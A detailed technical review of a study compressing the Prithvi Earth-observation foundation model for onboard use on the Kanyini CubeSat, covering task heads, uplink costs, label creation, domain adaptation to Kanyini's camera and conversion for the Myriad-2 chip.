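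The two projects also differ in how they trained their small models. According to IBM and NASA's *Prithvi-EO-2.0 tiny TL*, the developers trained the tiny model as a masked autoencoder on the same 4.2 million samples as its larger relatives, and the description mentions no teacher. TerraMind's developers took a similar approach. IBM's *TerraMind 1.0* describes all four sizes, from tiny to large, as pre-trained, and IBM and ESA's *TerraMind 1.0 tiny* describes the method as filling in masked pieces of data, again without mentioning distillation. TerraMind accepts radar and elevation data as well as optical images. Users can also select which optical bands to give it, which would suit a camera like Kanyini's that lacks some of those bands.

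Reports of how much accuracy the small models lose are vague. ESA Φ-lab's *Less is more* (2025) describes "little decrease in performance" for TerraMind tiny and small. IBM Research calls the small versions of both families comparable to the larger ones, but according to its description, Prithvi tiny scores lower than the larger versions.

The technology journalist McKay reports in *IBM, NASA & ESA Shrink TerraMind & Prithvi AI Models for Edge Devices* that Prithvi tiny is 120 times smaller than the 600M model and loses less than 10% of its performance. But 10% is a wide margin in this field. The 600M-TL model averaged 75.6 on GEO-Bench, and a score 10% lower would be about 68, below the first Prithvi's 69.9. McKay also reports that Prithvi tiny processed 329 tiles a second on the iX10, a satellite computer built by the Swedish company Unibap, while TerraMind tiny processed 325 with twice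 as many bands.

Prithvi tiny, which is about a quarter of the size of compact Prithvi, would have been an obvious alternative for the Adelaide team. But it came out late in the project, and its input includes two bands that neither Kanyini nor IMAGIN-e records. Du and colleagues compared compact Prithvi only with the original and their own other versions, so their results do not show which of the two small models is more accurate.

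## One encoder, several tasks: the task heads and the cost of uploading them

After distillation, the small encoder could describe an image but could not map anything, so Du and colleagues trained a separate head for each of five tasks: deciding whether a tile is cloudy, and mapping clouds, flood water, landslides and forest biomass. They kept the encoder's weights fixed, or frozen, throughout.

Training on labelled tiles adjusts only the head's weights, so the frozen encoder produces the same embeddings for a tile whichever head follows. A satellite could therefore run the encoder once per tile and pass the result to several heads. Freezing the encoder also reduces the compute needed for training. *Analemma ∞* (2026), a benchmark for geospatial models, ran each frozen encoder once over each version of its images, saved the embeddings, and used them to train 1,410 heads on a single GPU.

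The disadvantage is that a head can use only the information the encoder's output retains. Compact Prithvi learned from images with 30-metre pixels, mostly clear skies and atmospheric effects removed. The labelled images for its five tasks have 10- or 20-metre pixels, and those for clouds and floods still include atmospheric effects. A frozen encoder cannot adjust to these differences, so the heads have to compensate for them.

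### Three designs of head

The head that labels a tile as cloudy or not cloudy takes in only the class token, the list of 256 numbers that summarises the tile, and outputs a score for each label. It has two layers, and in each layer every output depends on every input. The reported size fits a middle layer of 512 numbers, which gives 256 × 512 + 512 weights in the first layer and 512 × 2 + 2 in the second, or 132,610 in all.

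For cloud and landslide maps, the team used a decoder modelled on U-Net. It arranges the 196 patch embeddings in their 14 by 14 grid and doubles the grid's width and height in each of four stages, to 28, 56, 112 and 224, the tile's width in pixels. The first three stages also bring in embeddings from earlier layers of the encoder and blend each cell with its neighbours. The final stage gives every pixel a score for each class.

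In an ordinary U-Net, the early layers work on a finer grid, and these extra connections restore detail that the later layers have lost. Prithvi's layers all use the same coarse grid, so the head must work out where a cloud's edge crosses a 256-pixel patch from the 256 numbers that each layer outputs for that patch.

The third design, for floods and biomass, follows a network called UPerNet. One part averages the encoder's last grid over regions of several sizes, so the prediction for a pixel can depend on its wider surroundings. Another part refines the grids from four encoder layers, enlarges them to a common size and merges them. For floods, the head scores each pixel as water or dry land. For biomass, it estimates each pixel's value in tonnes per hectare.

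| Part | Used for | Weights | Size at 32 bits | Size at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer head | Cloudy or not | 133,000 | 0.51 MB | 0.25 MB |
| UNet-style head | Cloud maps, landslides | 726,000 | 2.8 MB | 1.4 MB |
| UPerNet-style head | Floods, biomass | 2.87 million | 11.0 MB | 5.5 MB |
| Compact encoder | All five tasks | 19.2 million | 73.3 MB | 36.7 MB |

The map-drawing heads shrank much less than the encoder. A UPerNet-style head for the original Prithvi has 3.82 million weights, only a third more than the version for compact Prithvi, because most of its layers do not depend on embedding length. The head is about 1% the size of the original encoder but 15% the size of the compact one. Compression therefore made the whole model easier to upload but reduced the relative saving from uploading only a head.

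### The labelled images

The five tasks use four public datasets, all based on Sentinel-2 images.

| Dataset | Task | Images | Width of each image | Pixel size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 Cloud Mask Catalogue | Cloudy or not; cloud maps | 513 | 1,024 pixels | 20 m |
| Sen1Floods11 | Floods | 446 | 512 pixels | 10 m |
| Landslide4Sense | Landslides | 4,884 | 128 pixels | 10 m |
| BioMassters | Forest biomass | 11,463 | 256 pixels | 10 m |

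The cloud catalogue covers many regions of the world and has a mask that marks every pixel as cloudy or clear. The team cut the catalogue's images into 2,052 smaller ones. For the cloudy-or-not task, they labelled an image cloudy if cloud covered more than 70% of it.

The floods in Sen1Floods11 took place on six continents between 2018 and 2020. About 10% of the pixels are water, 77% are dry and 13% have no data. The landslide images come from mountain regions around the world and date from 2015 to 2021. Landslides cover about 2% of the area in these images.

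BioMassters covers above-ground biomass, which NASA describes as all living biomass above the soil. Its reference maps come from Finland, where aircraft measured the forests with lidar (laser pulses that record the height of the canopy and the ground). Finnish agencies combined the lidar data with aerial photographs and field plots to estimate the biomass in each 10-metre square.

### Weighting the mistakes

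The team allowed for the different costs of false positives and false negatives by giving the classes different weights in the loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{y_i}\,\ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of tiles or pixels, $p_i$ is the probability the head gave to the correct class, and $w_{y_i}$ is the weight of that class. For clouds, the weight was 2 for "not cloudy" and 1 for "cloudy". If the head gives a clear tile a 90% chance of being cloudy, then $p_i$ is 0.1 and the loss is 2 × 2.3 = 4.6. The opposite mistake, made with the same confidence, has a loss of 2.3.

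The weights change the point at which the head decides that a tile is cloudy. Suppose that a fraction $c$ of all tiles with a certain appearance really are cloudy. The output $q$ that minimises the loss for those tiles is

$$q = \frac{c}{c+2(1-c)}$$

This exceeds one half only when $c$ is more than two-thirds. An ideal head would therefore label a tile cloudy only if the true chance of cloud was above 67%. The satellite would send down more useless images but delete fewer good ones.

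*CloudScout* (2020) describes the cloud detector on ESA's Φ-sat-1, an earlier small satellite that tested onboard cloud filtering. The detector used the same 70% threshold for a cloudy image, and its developers also doubled the penalty for false positives.

For floods and landslides, the Adelaide team gave the rarer class a weight of 4 and the background 1. With these weights, an ideal head would mark a pixel as water whenever the true chance of water was above 20%. Biomass has no classes, so the team trained that head to reduce the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between estimated and true biomass.

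### The original against compact Prithvi

Compact Prithvi performed about as well as the original on all five tasks. On both cloud tasks, the two models differed by less than one percentage point, and the compact model had fewer false positives. Its biomass error was within 3% of the original's. Flood and landslide results were also close, and most differences were no larger than those between repeated runs of the same model. The team judged the distilled version with an embedding dimension of 256 to be the best balance of size and performance among all the compressed versions, including those trained without a teacher.

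The actual scores are less impressive than the comparison, at least for floods. On the original test images, compact Prithvi classified about 88% of tiles correctly and had an mIoU of about 84% for cloud maps. For floods, its mIoU was 79%, but its IoU for water alone was only about 64%. These scores are derived from the preprint's results on Kanyini's images before the team retrained the heads, and from the change it reports between the original images and Kanyini's.

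Szwarcman and colleagues reported a water IoU of 82% for the 300M Prithvi on the same flood dataset. Since compression made little difference in the Adelaide test, the original model probably scored far below 82% there too. The most likely reasons are the missing shortwave infrared bands and the frozen encoder. The two teams may also have divided the images differently between training and testing. Compact Prithvi therefore seems to have matched a weakened version of the original on floods.

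The cloud results fit the 2:1 weighting. One caption in the preprint appears to swap the F1 score with the false positives. With that corrected, the numbers imply that about half of the test tiles were cloudy. The head missed about 17% of the cloudy tiles and wrongly marked about 7% of the clear ones, which a satellite would lose if it deleted every tile marked as cloudy. False positives made up 3.5% of all the tiles. The limit for Φ-sat-1 was 1.2%, but that mission used different test images.

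The five-task test also does not show how much the encoder contributes to the scores. Every encoder tested was a version of Prithvi, and the larger heads have up to 2.9 million trainable weights of their own. If such a head can solve much of a task from almost any reasonable set of image features, a damaged encoder would score nearly as well as a good one. A frozen encoder with random weights would have been a useful control. This concern applies less to the two-layer cloud head, which has few weights and receives only the class token.

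### When sharing an encoder saves uplink

According to NASA, researchers who want to add a task in orbit need to upload only "a small extra decoder package", which takes far less bandwidth than a whole new model. That is clearly true if the new model is another copy of Prithvi, but engineers could instead upload a small network built for that task alone.

Let $E$ be the size of the encoder, $h$ the size of a head, and $s$ the size of a complete single-task network. For $n$ tasks, the shared design requires an upload of $E + nh$ and the separate networks require $ns$. Sharing saves uplink if

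$$E + nh < ns, \quad\text{or}\quad n > \frac{E}{s-h} \quad\text{with } s > h$$

If a head is as large as a complete network, sharing never saves anything, however many tasks there are.

Several papers give sizes that can stand in for $s$. CloudScout's network takes up 2.1 MB with 16-bit weights. *In-orbit demonstration of a re-trainable machine learning payload for processing optical imagery* (Mateo-Garcia, Veitch-Michaelis and colleagues, 2023) compared flood-mapping networks for a D-Orbit spacecraft launched in June 2021. At 16 bits, a simple five-layer network took up 0.54 MB, the more complex HRNet 8.3 MB, and a U-Net 15 MB. *Domain Adaptation for Satellite-Borne Hyperspectral Cloud Detection* (Du, Doan and colleagues, 2023) considered ResNet-50 for detecting clouds. ResNet-50 is the largest of these networks, at 94 MB with 32-bit weights or about 47 MB with 16-bit weights.

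The table compares each network with compact Prithvi's head for the same job, all at 16 bits. The last column applies if each additional task needs a network and a head of the same sizes.

| Single-task network | Its size | Compact Prithvi's head | Tasks needed before sharing saves uplink |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudScout (cloudy or not) | 2.1 MB | 0.25 MB | About 20 |
| Five-layer network (floods) | 0.54 MB | 5.5 MB | Never |
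| HRNet (floods) | 8.3 MB | 5.5 MB | About 13 |
| U-Net (floods) | 15 MB | 5.5 MB | 4 |
| ResNet-50 (cloudy or not) | 47 MB | 0.25 MB | 1 |

Sharing one encoder therefore saves uplink after a few tasks compared with large networks, but only after many tasks, or never, compared with networks designed for narrow uplinks. The flood results depend partly on which head is used. If the 1.4 MB UNet-style head worked as well for floods, sharing would save uplink from the sixth task compared with HRNet and from the third compared with U-Net, but would still never save any compared with the five-layer network.

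Small networks can also do more than one task. The flood networks Mateo-Garcia and colleagues tested mark water, cloud and land in a single map. CloudScout's network and the five-layer one would together produce a cloudy-or-not label, a cloud map and a flood map in about 2.6 MB. Compact Prithvi with three heads for the same outputs takes up 43.8 MB, about 17 times as much.

The choice depends on accuracy as well as size, and the smaller networks may be less accurate, especially where labels are scarce. In a coastal mapping test that NASA describes, the 300M Prithvi had an IoU for water of 82% with only 5% of the labels, compared with 69% for a U-Net. With all the labels, the U-Net had the higher IoU, 92% compared with 89% for Prithvi.

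### How long an upload takes

Satellite operators usually give most of their radio capacity to the downlink, because images and status reports take up far more data than commands. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured average speeds of close to 100 megabits per second down and about 12 up on a working satellite in low orbit (*Resource-Aware Parameter-Efficient Model Adaptation for Onboard High-Dimensional Data*).

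At 12 megabits per second, compact Prithvi's encoder would take about 26 seconds to upload at 16 bits. The flood head would take 4 seconds and the cloudy-or-not head a fifth of a second. A mission with one satellite could easily upload either design at that speed, so the difference in size would hardly matter, but it would matter more to an operator who had to update hundreds of satellites.

Other missions have had much tighter limits. Φ-sat-1's designers limited the whole network to 5 MB so they could replace it from the ground. Compact Prithvi's flood head alone would exceed that at 16 bits. On the D-Orbit spacecraft, each uploaded packet had to be smaller than 500 kilobytes. The cloudy-or-not head would fit in one packet. If the operators could split the larger files, the flood head would need 12 packets and the encoder 77.

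At a hundredth of the link capacity that Zhang and colleagues measured, uploading the encoder would take about 43 minutes. A satellite in low orbit typically stays in view of a ground station for about ten minutes at most, so the upload would need at least five passes. The flood head would take a little over six minutes and the cloudy-or-not head 18 seconds. A small head would be very useful on a link this slow, but only if the encoder were already aboard.

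### If the encoder is aboard before launch

Engineers can load the encoder before launch, which removes $E$ from the uplink calculation. Each task added later requires an upload of $h$ with a shared encoder or $s$ with a separate network, so sharing reduces the uplink from the first new task if $h < s$.

Compact Prithvi's head for deciding whether a tile is cloudy is about an eighth the size of CloudScout's network. Its flood head is about a third the size of the U-Net but ten times the size of the five-layer network. NASA's argument is therefore strongest when the encoder is already aboard and the new task needs a simple label, or when the alternative is a large network.

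The Adelaide team could not install the encoder before launch, because Kanyini and IMAGIN-e both launched before the Prithvi-EO-2.0 paper appeared. The team had to upload the encoder to the space station, along with its heads, test images and the software to run them.

Operators may also need to retrain a model for a new camera or changed conditions. If the encoder is frozen, they can replace just the head, but single-task networks don't always need a full replacement either. In 2023, Du and colleagues adapted ResNet-50 to a new sensor by changing only 1% of its weights. At 32 bits each, those weights would take up about 0.9 MB, plus a list of their positions, compared with 0.5 MB for compact Prithvi's cloudy-or-not head.

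Zhang and colleagues used another method, low-rank adaptation, which replaces a large table of changes with the product of two thin ones:

$$W = W_0 + \alpha BA$$

$W_0$ is the table of weights already on the satellite, $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, and $B$ and $A$ are the thin tables that the ground station sends. For a table of 256 by 256 weights, two thin tables of width four would together contain 2,048 numbers instead of 65,536, or about 3% as many. Like the 1% method, this requires only a copy of the network already in orbit, not a foundation model.

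Engineers also have to store the shared encoder separately from the heads to benefit from it. For the tests on Kanyini's hardware, Du and colleagues converted the encoder "with task heads" into the format that the AI chip requires, which suggests that each task's file contained its own copy of the encoder. If so, adding flood mapping in that format would mean uploading about 42 MB rather than 5.5 MB. Engineers could convert the parts separately, but the satellite's software would then have to pass the outputs of several encoder layers to each map-drawing head. The team does not report uploading only a head for use with an encoder already in orbit.

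## Adapting the model to Kanyini's camera

The task heads for clouds and floods were originally trained on Sentinel-2 images with pixels 20 and 10 metres wide, while Kanyini's pixels are 75 metres wide. Du and colleagues first ran compact Prithvi on Kanyini's images with its heads unchanged. It correctly labelled only 39.77% of tiles as cloudy or not cloudy, compared with about 88% of the original test images, but its flood maps scored slightly higher than before. The team then retrained the heads on Kanyini's images, and cloud accuracy rose to 97.22%.

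### Why a model can fail on a new camera

A domain gap is a difference between the images a model learned from and the images it processes in use. Du and colleagues consider pixel size a main cause of the gap here. One Kanyini pixel covers as much ground as 14 pixels of 20 metres or 56 pixels of 10 metres, so small features blend into their surroundings.

Suppose a river 30 metres wide crosses a pasture, and water reflects 2% of near-infrared light while grass reflects 40%. In an image with 10-metre pixels, the river is a dark line three pixels wide. In a Kanyini image, it fills 40% of a pixel's width, so the pixel's value is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 40% = 24.8%, which resembles neither water nor grass. The encoder's patches also grow from 320 metres wide in a 20-metre image to 1.2 kilometres in a Kanyini image, so a patch may contain several small clouds instead of part of one.

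Cameras also differ in their calibration, their noise and the exact colours they record. Three of the four Kanyini bands the team used are centred within about 0.005 micrometres of the matching Sentinel-2 bands. The fourth stands in for Sentinel-2's green band, which is centred at 0.56 micrometres, but it is listed at 0.60, which is orange light. This may be a misprint, because one of Kanyini's 50 bands should lie closer to 0.56.

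An earlier experiment suggests that pixel size is only part of the problem. In 2023, Du and colleagues trained cloud detectors on Sentinel-2 images at 20 metres and tested them on Landsat 9 images at 30 metres, a much smaller change in resolution than the one to Kanyini. They then tried two ways to adapt the detectors. The first was to retrain some of the weights on labelled Landsat images. The second, called Tent, adjusts a few of the network's internal settings to make its predictions more confident. Tent needs no labels and could run on a satellite.

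| Network | Colour bands | Accuracy on Sentinel-2 | Accuracy on Landsat 9 | After Tent | After retraining with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudScout | 3 | 92.1% | 66.4% | 81.2% | 89.2% |
| CloudScout | 8 | 92.4% | 52.0% | 63.6% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 93.1% | 90.8% | 90.8% | 88.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 93.8% | 56.8% | 70.8% | 95.2% |

The loss ranged from 2 to 40 points, depending on the network and the number of bands. With eight bands, all of CloudScout's mistakes on Landsat images were clear images marked as cloudy. Tent helped in three of the four cases but left the eight-band networks far below their original accuracy, which is a good reason to collect labels for a new camera.

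The team could have separated the effect of pixel size from the other effects of Kanyini's camera by averaging Sentinel-2 images down to 75 metres and repeating the test. They report no such test, so their emphasis on resolution is plausible but unproven.

### Forty scenes

Du and colleagues selected 40 scenes from the images Kanyini sent down before its camera stopped responding. The camera maker's software had already corrected the raw frames and aligned the bands. The team kept four of the 50 bands, set negative and missing values to zero, scaled the rest to between 0 and 1, and cut each scene into 88 tiles, for a total of 3,520.

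Prithvi in Orbit assigns whole scenes, rather than single tiles, to either training or testing. Neighbouring tiles share the same weather, light and landscape, so a model trained on one tile would have an unfair advantage when tested on its neighbour. The cloud test set has 792 tiles, or nine whole scenes, and the flood test set has 880, or ten.

The size of the training sets is less certain. The team writes that it trained the cloud heads on 33 scenes, but 33 and 9 add up to more than 40. If 33 is the total for that task, 24 scenes (2,112 tiles) were left for training. For floods, the team reports 30 scenes, which could mean either 30 training scenes or 20.

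Clear tiles far outnumbered cloudy ones. To train the head that labels whole tiles, the team sampled cloudy tiles more often, so that each round of training had equal numbers of both. For cloud mapping, they discarded most of the nearly cloudless tiles, leaving as many as there were tiles with at least 70% cloud, and kept all the tiles in between. They reduced the number of dry tiles for flood mapping in the same way.

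### How the team made the labels

Nobody had marked the clouds and water in these scenes, so the team used two formulas to draw a first version of the labels and then corrected it by hand. The formula for water is the Normalized Difference Water Index:

$$\text{NDWI} = \frac{\text{green} - \text{near infrared}}{\text{green} + \text{near infrared}}$$

Suppose a pixel of clear water reflects 8% of green light and 2% of near infrared. Its index is (0.08 − 0.02)/(0.08 + 0.02) = 0.6. A pixel of grass might reflect the same 8% of green but 40% of near infrared, which gives −0.32/0.48 = −0.67. Muddy water that reflects 12% of green and 10% of near infrared has an index of only 0.09.

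To turn the index into a map, the software needs a threshold above which a pixel counts as water. Otsu's method finds one for each scene by trying every possible threshold $t$ and choosing the one that separates the pixels most clearly into two groups:

$$S(t) = w_0\,w_1\,(\mu_0 - \mu_1)^2$$

Here $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of pixels below and above the threshold, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the average index values of the two groups. For example, suppose six pixels have values of −0.7, −0.6, −0.5, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. A threshold between −0.5 and 0.1 makes two groups of three, with averages of −0.6 and 0.4, and $S$ is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.0² = 0.25. Moving the threshold above the muddy pixel at 0.1 lowers $S$ to 0.21, so the method counts that pixel as water. Otsu's method always produces two groups, even in a scene without water, where it might separate damp ground from dry, so its results need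 to be checked by hand.

The cloud labels began with an index called the Haze Optimized Transform (HOT). In 2002, Zhang, Guindon and Cihlar, in *An Image Transform to Characterize and Compensate for Spatial Variations*, showed that if one plots the red brightness of clear land against its blue brightness, most kinds of surface fall close to a straight line. Haze and cloud add more blue than red, which moves a pixel away from the line. The index is the pixel's distance from it:

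$$\text{HOT} = \text{blue}\,\sin\theta - \text{red}\,\cos\theta$$

The angle $\theta$ is the slope angle of the line. This version leaves out the point where the line crosses the red axis, which changes every pixel's value by the same amount and makes no difference to Otsu's method. Zhu and Helmer (2018), in *An automatic method for screening clouds and cloud shadows*, included that point, $b$, and wrote the distance in terms of the slope $m$:

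$$\text{HOT} = \frac{|m\cdot\text{blue} - \text{red} + b|}{\sqrt{1+m^2}}$$

The formula printed in the Kanyini preprint is different:

$$\text{HOT} = |m\cdot\text{blue} - \text{red}| + \frac{b}{\sqrt{1+m^2}}$$

Here $b$ is outside the absolute value and the square root divides only $b$, so the formula no longer gives the distance from the clear line. Du and colleagues followed *Demonstrating Onboard Inference for Earth Science Applications with Spectral Analysis Algorithms* (Zilberstein, Candela and colleagues, 2025), which contains the same formula, so they probably copied the mistake.

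The error in the printed formula may have done little harm. For a line with $m$ = 4/3 and $b$ = −0.08, a clear pixel with blue 0.12 and red 0.08 lies on the line, and a cloudy pixel with blue 0.45 and red 0.42 lies 0.06 away from it. The printed formula gives 0.032 and 0.132. For pixels on the hazy side of this line, its values are the true distances multiplied by 5/3, plus 0.032, so Otsu's method would split the pixels the same way. This works because $b$ is negative, as it normally is in images that haven't been corrected for the atmosphere, since air scatters extra blue light even over dark ground. With a positive $b$, the formula could put pixels in the wrong order. The team's software may also have used the correct formula.

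A second departure, in the choice of pixels used to fit the clear line, could matter more. Zhu and Helmer used pixels with blue reflectance from 0 to 0.15, a range that includes most kinds of clear land. Both later teams describe using the 0.15% of pixels with the lowest blue values, which is about 6,600 of the 4.4 million pixels in a Kanyini scene. A line fitted to such a narrow range of blue values has a much less certain slope, and any error in the slope has a larger effect on brighter pixels, such as clouds.

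Even the correct formulas have known weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues found that snow and some water bodies looked like haze. They suggested removing snow using a shortwave infrared band, which Kanyini doesn't have. Zhu and Helmer designed a separate index for water, because clear water lies off the line for land. Zilberstein and colleagues, whose satellite also lacked shortwave infrared, found that some snow and shorelines were mislabeled as cloud, and some shadows and urban areas as water.

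People on both projects checked the results. Du and colleagues do not say how many labels they changed or how they handled doubtful pixels.

### The scores before retraining

The team reports the effect of the new camera as changes "by" so many per cent, such as a fall of 48.2% in cloud accuracy. These are percentage points, and the flood scores prove it. For a single class, F1 can be calculated from IoU:

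$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1+\text{IoU}}$$

On Kanyini's images, the IoU for water was 72.87%, a reported gain of 8.5%, and the F1 was 84.31%, a reported gain of 6.0%. The two gains agree if they are in percentage points, since the earlier IoU would be 64.4%, which corresponds to an F1 of 78.3%, 6.0 points below 84.31%. If they were relative gains, the earlier IoU would be 67.2%, which corresponds to an F1 of 80.3%, but the reported gain in F1 would imply 79.5%.

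The caption with the cloud scores appears to swap two labels, giving 57.70% as the F1 and 47.41% as the false positives. The tile count supports this, because 57.70% of the 792 test tiles is 457, while 47.41% is not a whole number. With the labels exchanged, all the scores agree. The model found 215 of the 235 cloudy tiles, but it also marked 457 of the 557 clear tiles as cloudy.

Labelling every tile "not cloudy" would have scored 70.3%, far above the model's 39.77%. A satellite that used this model to decide which tiles to delete would have lost 82% of its clear ones. The original training had penalised false clouds twice as heavily as missed clouds, but this did not prevent false clouds with the new camera. The cloud maps also showed too much cloud. They were wrong for 45% of pixels, nearly all of them clear ground marked as cloud.

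For floods, the mIoU rose by 3.4 points to 82.40%. Du and colleagues suggest that Kanyini's images may resemble the encoder's training images more closely in this case. This explanation is weak because both tasks used the same camera and encoder, so a general resemblance between the images should have helped with clouds too.

The higher scores seem to have a simpler explanation. Water covered about a fifth of the Kanyini test pixels, compared with 11.5% of the usable pixels in the original flood dataset, and IoU tends to be higher for a class that covers more of the image. Only the scores for water and the averages that include it went up. The IoU for dry land, calculated from the other figures, fell from about 93.6% to 91.9%, and the share of wrongly marked pixels rose from about 5.7% to 6.6%.

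Suppose a model finds a share $r$ of the water and wrongly marks a share $f$ of the dry land. If water covers a share $p$ of the pixels, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{rp}{p+f(1-p)}$$

With $r$ = 90% and $f$ = 5%, the IoU is 65% when water covers 11.5% of the image and 75% when it covers 20%. The score rises by ten points even though the model is just as likely to misclassify a given water or land pixel. The model could therefore have become slightly worse at finding water and still shown the reported rise of 8.5 points. Still, the flood head handled the new camera's images far better than the cloud heads did, possibly because open water is dark in near infrared at any pixel size.

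### Retraining from three starting points

Du and colleagues then retrained on Kanyini's images, starting from three different networks:

- a network with compact Prithvi's design but random weights in both encoder and head
- compact Prithvi's encoder with a random head
- compact Prithvi's encoder with the head already trained on Sentinel-2 images

The researchers kept compact Prithvi's encoder frozen and trained only its heads. They apparently trained all the weights of the random network, since freezing its encoder would have made the comparison a very different test. They trained each network with 100%, 50% and 25% of the labelled images, and repeated every run with five random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the images.

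For clouds, both versions with compact Prithvi's encoder beat the randomly initialized network, and the one with the trained cloud head did best overall. The advantage was largest when labels were scarce. The trained head had been wrong about most Kanyini tiles, but it was still a better starting point than random weights.

Mapping floods was harder. With all the labels, compact Prithvi with a random head did worse than the network trained from scratch. Training could adjust about 22 million weights in that network to suit Kanyini's images, but only the 2.9 million in the head of the frozen version. With an already trained head, compact Prithvi matched the network trained from scratch when all the labels were used and did better when there were fewer. Both heads received the same output from the frozen encoder, so that output must have contained enough information to map the water. The random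 head had failed to learn how to use it from Kanyini's images alone.

The team concludes that the foundation model substantially reduces the number of labels needed for a new camera, and performs strongly with a quarter of them. The results support this when the model is compared with the same network trained from scratch, but that is a weak baseline. Vision transformers usually need many images to learn well without pretraining, and here there were a few thousand tiles at most. A small convolutional network, such as a U-Net, would have been a stronger baseline. The best version of the foundation model also benefited from the labelled Sentinel-2 images its head had trained on, which were not used to train the network that started from scratch. A fairer test of the encoder would have trained that network on those images first.

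The meaning of "a quarter of the labels" also depends on how the team chose them. Du and colleagues do not specify whether they used a quarter of the tiles from every scene or a quarter of the scenes. Using fewer scenes would be a much harder test, since tiles from every scene would still include every landscape and kind of weather in the training set. It would also be closer to the position of a new mission in its first weeks.

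### The scores after retraining

The retrained model did much better on every measure. The scores for the original images in this table come from subtracting the reported changes.

| Task | Measure | Original test images | Kanyini, before retraining | Kanyini, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy or not | Accuracy | 88.0% | 39.77% | 97.22% |
| Cloudy or not | False positives, share of all tiles | 3.5% | 57.70% | 0.76% |
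| Cloud maps | mIoU | 83.9% | 37.17% | 90.14% |
| Cloud maps | Pixels marked correctly | 91.2% | 54.97% | 95.18% |
| Floods | mIoU | 79.0% | 82.40% | 91.45% |
| Floods | IoU for water | 64.4% | 72.87% | 86.49% |

The model now classified 770 of the 792 cloud test tiles correctly. It marked 6 clear tiles as cloudy, down from 457, which would have met the 1.2% limit on false positives for Φ-sat-1. It missed 16 of the 235 cloudy tiles. In the flood maps, the share of wrong pixels fell from about 6.6% to 2.9%.

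But the tiles come from only nine or ten scenes, and tiles from the same scene tend to be similar in difficulty. Training with five random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance in training, but not how much the scores would change with other scenes.

After retraining, the model scored higher on Kanyini's images than it had on the images its heads were first trained for, even though Kanyini's pixels are coarser. One likely reason is that the Kanyini labels are easier to reproduce, because they came largely from formulas that use two bands each, and the model receives all of those bands. Zilberstein and colleagues trained small U-Nets (about 4.5 megabytes) on labels made in much the same way for other satellites, and these classified 97.5% of pixels correctly for cloud and 87.3% for water.

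A satellite could also calculate the formulas itself. The water index takes one subtraction, one addition and one division per pixel, which is very little work even for a slow processor. The team could have measured how much better the model is than the formulas by scoring the uncorrected formula maps against the corrected labels. If people had changed only 1% of the pixels, the water formula would have been 99% accurate, compared with about 97% for compact Prithvi. If they had changed 10%, the model would have been clearly better. The water IoU of 86.49% shows that the model can learn the labels, but without knowing how many pixels people changed, it doesn't show whether the model is better than the index.

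Errors that the checkers missed would distort the comparison further. If the formula marked a patch of snow as cloud and nobody noticed, a model that correctly identified the snow would get a lower score.

The model could still have practical advantages. It processes each tile separately, whereas Otsu's method needs the index values for the whole scene and can fail when the scene contains only one class. It may also have learned from the corrections to ignore shadows and bright roofs. But the "flood" labels mark all surface water, so neither the model nor the index can distinguish a flood from a lake without a map of where the water normally is.

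A foundation model would be more valuable for tasks without such a formula, but the team could not test those on Kanyini's images. None of the 40 scenes contained a visible landslide, and nobody had field plots or lidar measurements of forest biomass for the places and dates in the images.

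## Kanyini: tests on the ground copy, and why nothing ran on the satellite

Du and colleagues ran the retrained model on the engineering model of Kanyini's camera, a working copy of the flight hardware that stays on the ground. The retrained model was almost exactly as accurate there as on a workstation and took nine to ten minutes to process a scene. It never ran on Kanyini itself, although NASA's announcement describes a successful test on board. By July 2025, the satellite's operators had lost contact with its camera.

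### The satellite and its camera

Kanyini is a CubeSat, a small satellite built from units 10 centimetres wide. It has six units and is about the size of a cereal box. The South Australian government invested A$6.5 million in the mission, and SmartSat CRC's *Kanyini* gives its planned length as three years in low orbit. According to Cosmos' *Contact established with satellite Kanyini after launch*, it launched from California in August 2024 as one of 116 spacecraft on a SpaceX rocket.

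The camera is a HyperScout-2, made by the Dutch company Cosine. Peter Nikoloff, then the mission's director, told SatNews (2022) that the team needed a compact instrument that could still analyse land cover in detail, including crops, forests, inland water and coasts. After the launch, he told Cosmos that the team would look at using the camera's AI processor to reduce the data the satellite had to send down.

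HyperScout-2 has one sensor for its 50 colour bands and another that records heat in three thermal bands, with 330-metre pixels. Compact Prithvi does not use the thermal bands.

An Intel Atom processor with two 1.33-gigahertz cores and 2 gigabytes of working memory handles the images. It connects by USB to a board with a Myriad-2, an Intel chip that runs neural networks using little power. Each of the camera's storage units holds 64 gigabytes, enough for about 145 uncompressed scenes.

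A control unit stays on whenever the camera is in use and switches on the other parts as needed. For AI work, it powers the Atom, the Myriad-2 board and one storage unit. Du and colleagues do not list the sensors among the parts powered in this mode, so the camera may be unable to take new images while the AI model analyses old ones.

### Converting the model for the AI chip

The team had built the model in PyTorch, a software library for training neural networks. The Myriad-2 can't run PyTorch models directly, so the team had to convert each one. They first exported it to ONNX, a common exchange format that describes a network as a sequence of operations, such as multiplying by a table of weights or adding a constant. They then used Intel's OpenVINO software to translate the ONNX file into a format the chip can run, with one file for the network's structure and another for its weights.

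The Myriad-2 supports only some PyTorch operations, so the team had to adapt the model. Du and colleagues do not say which operations they changed. Another chip would need its own conversion, which they list among the limits of their method.

The second step also rounded the weights from 32 bits to 16 (FP32 to FP16), because the Myriad-2 requires it. This reduced their precision from about seven significant digits to about three. For example, a weight of 0.1234567 becomes 0.1234741, an error of about 0.014%. Many of these errors cancel out when the encoder adds up hundreds of products, because some weights round up and others round down.

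The scores barely changed:

| Task | Measure | Workstation, 32 bits | Engineering model, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy or not | Accuracy | 97.22% | 97.10% |
| Cloudy or not | F1 | 95.22% | 95.01% |
| Cloud maps | mIoU | 90.14% | 90.12% |
| Floods | mIoU | 91.45% | 91.56% |
| Floods | IoU for water | 86.49% | 86.64% |

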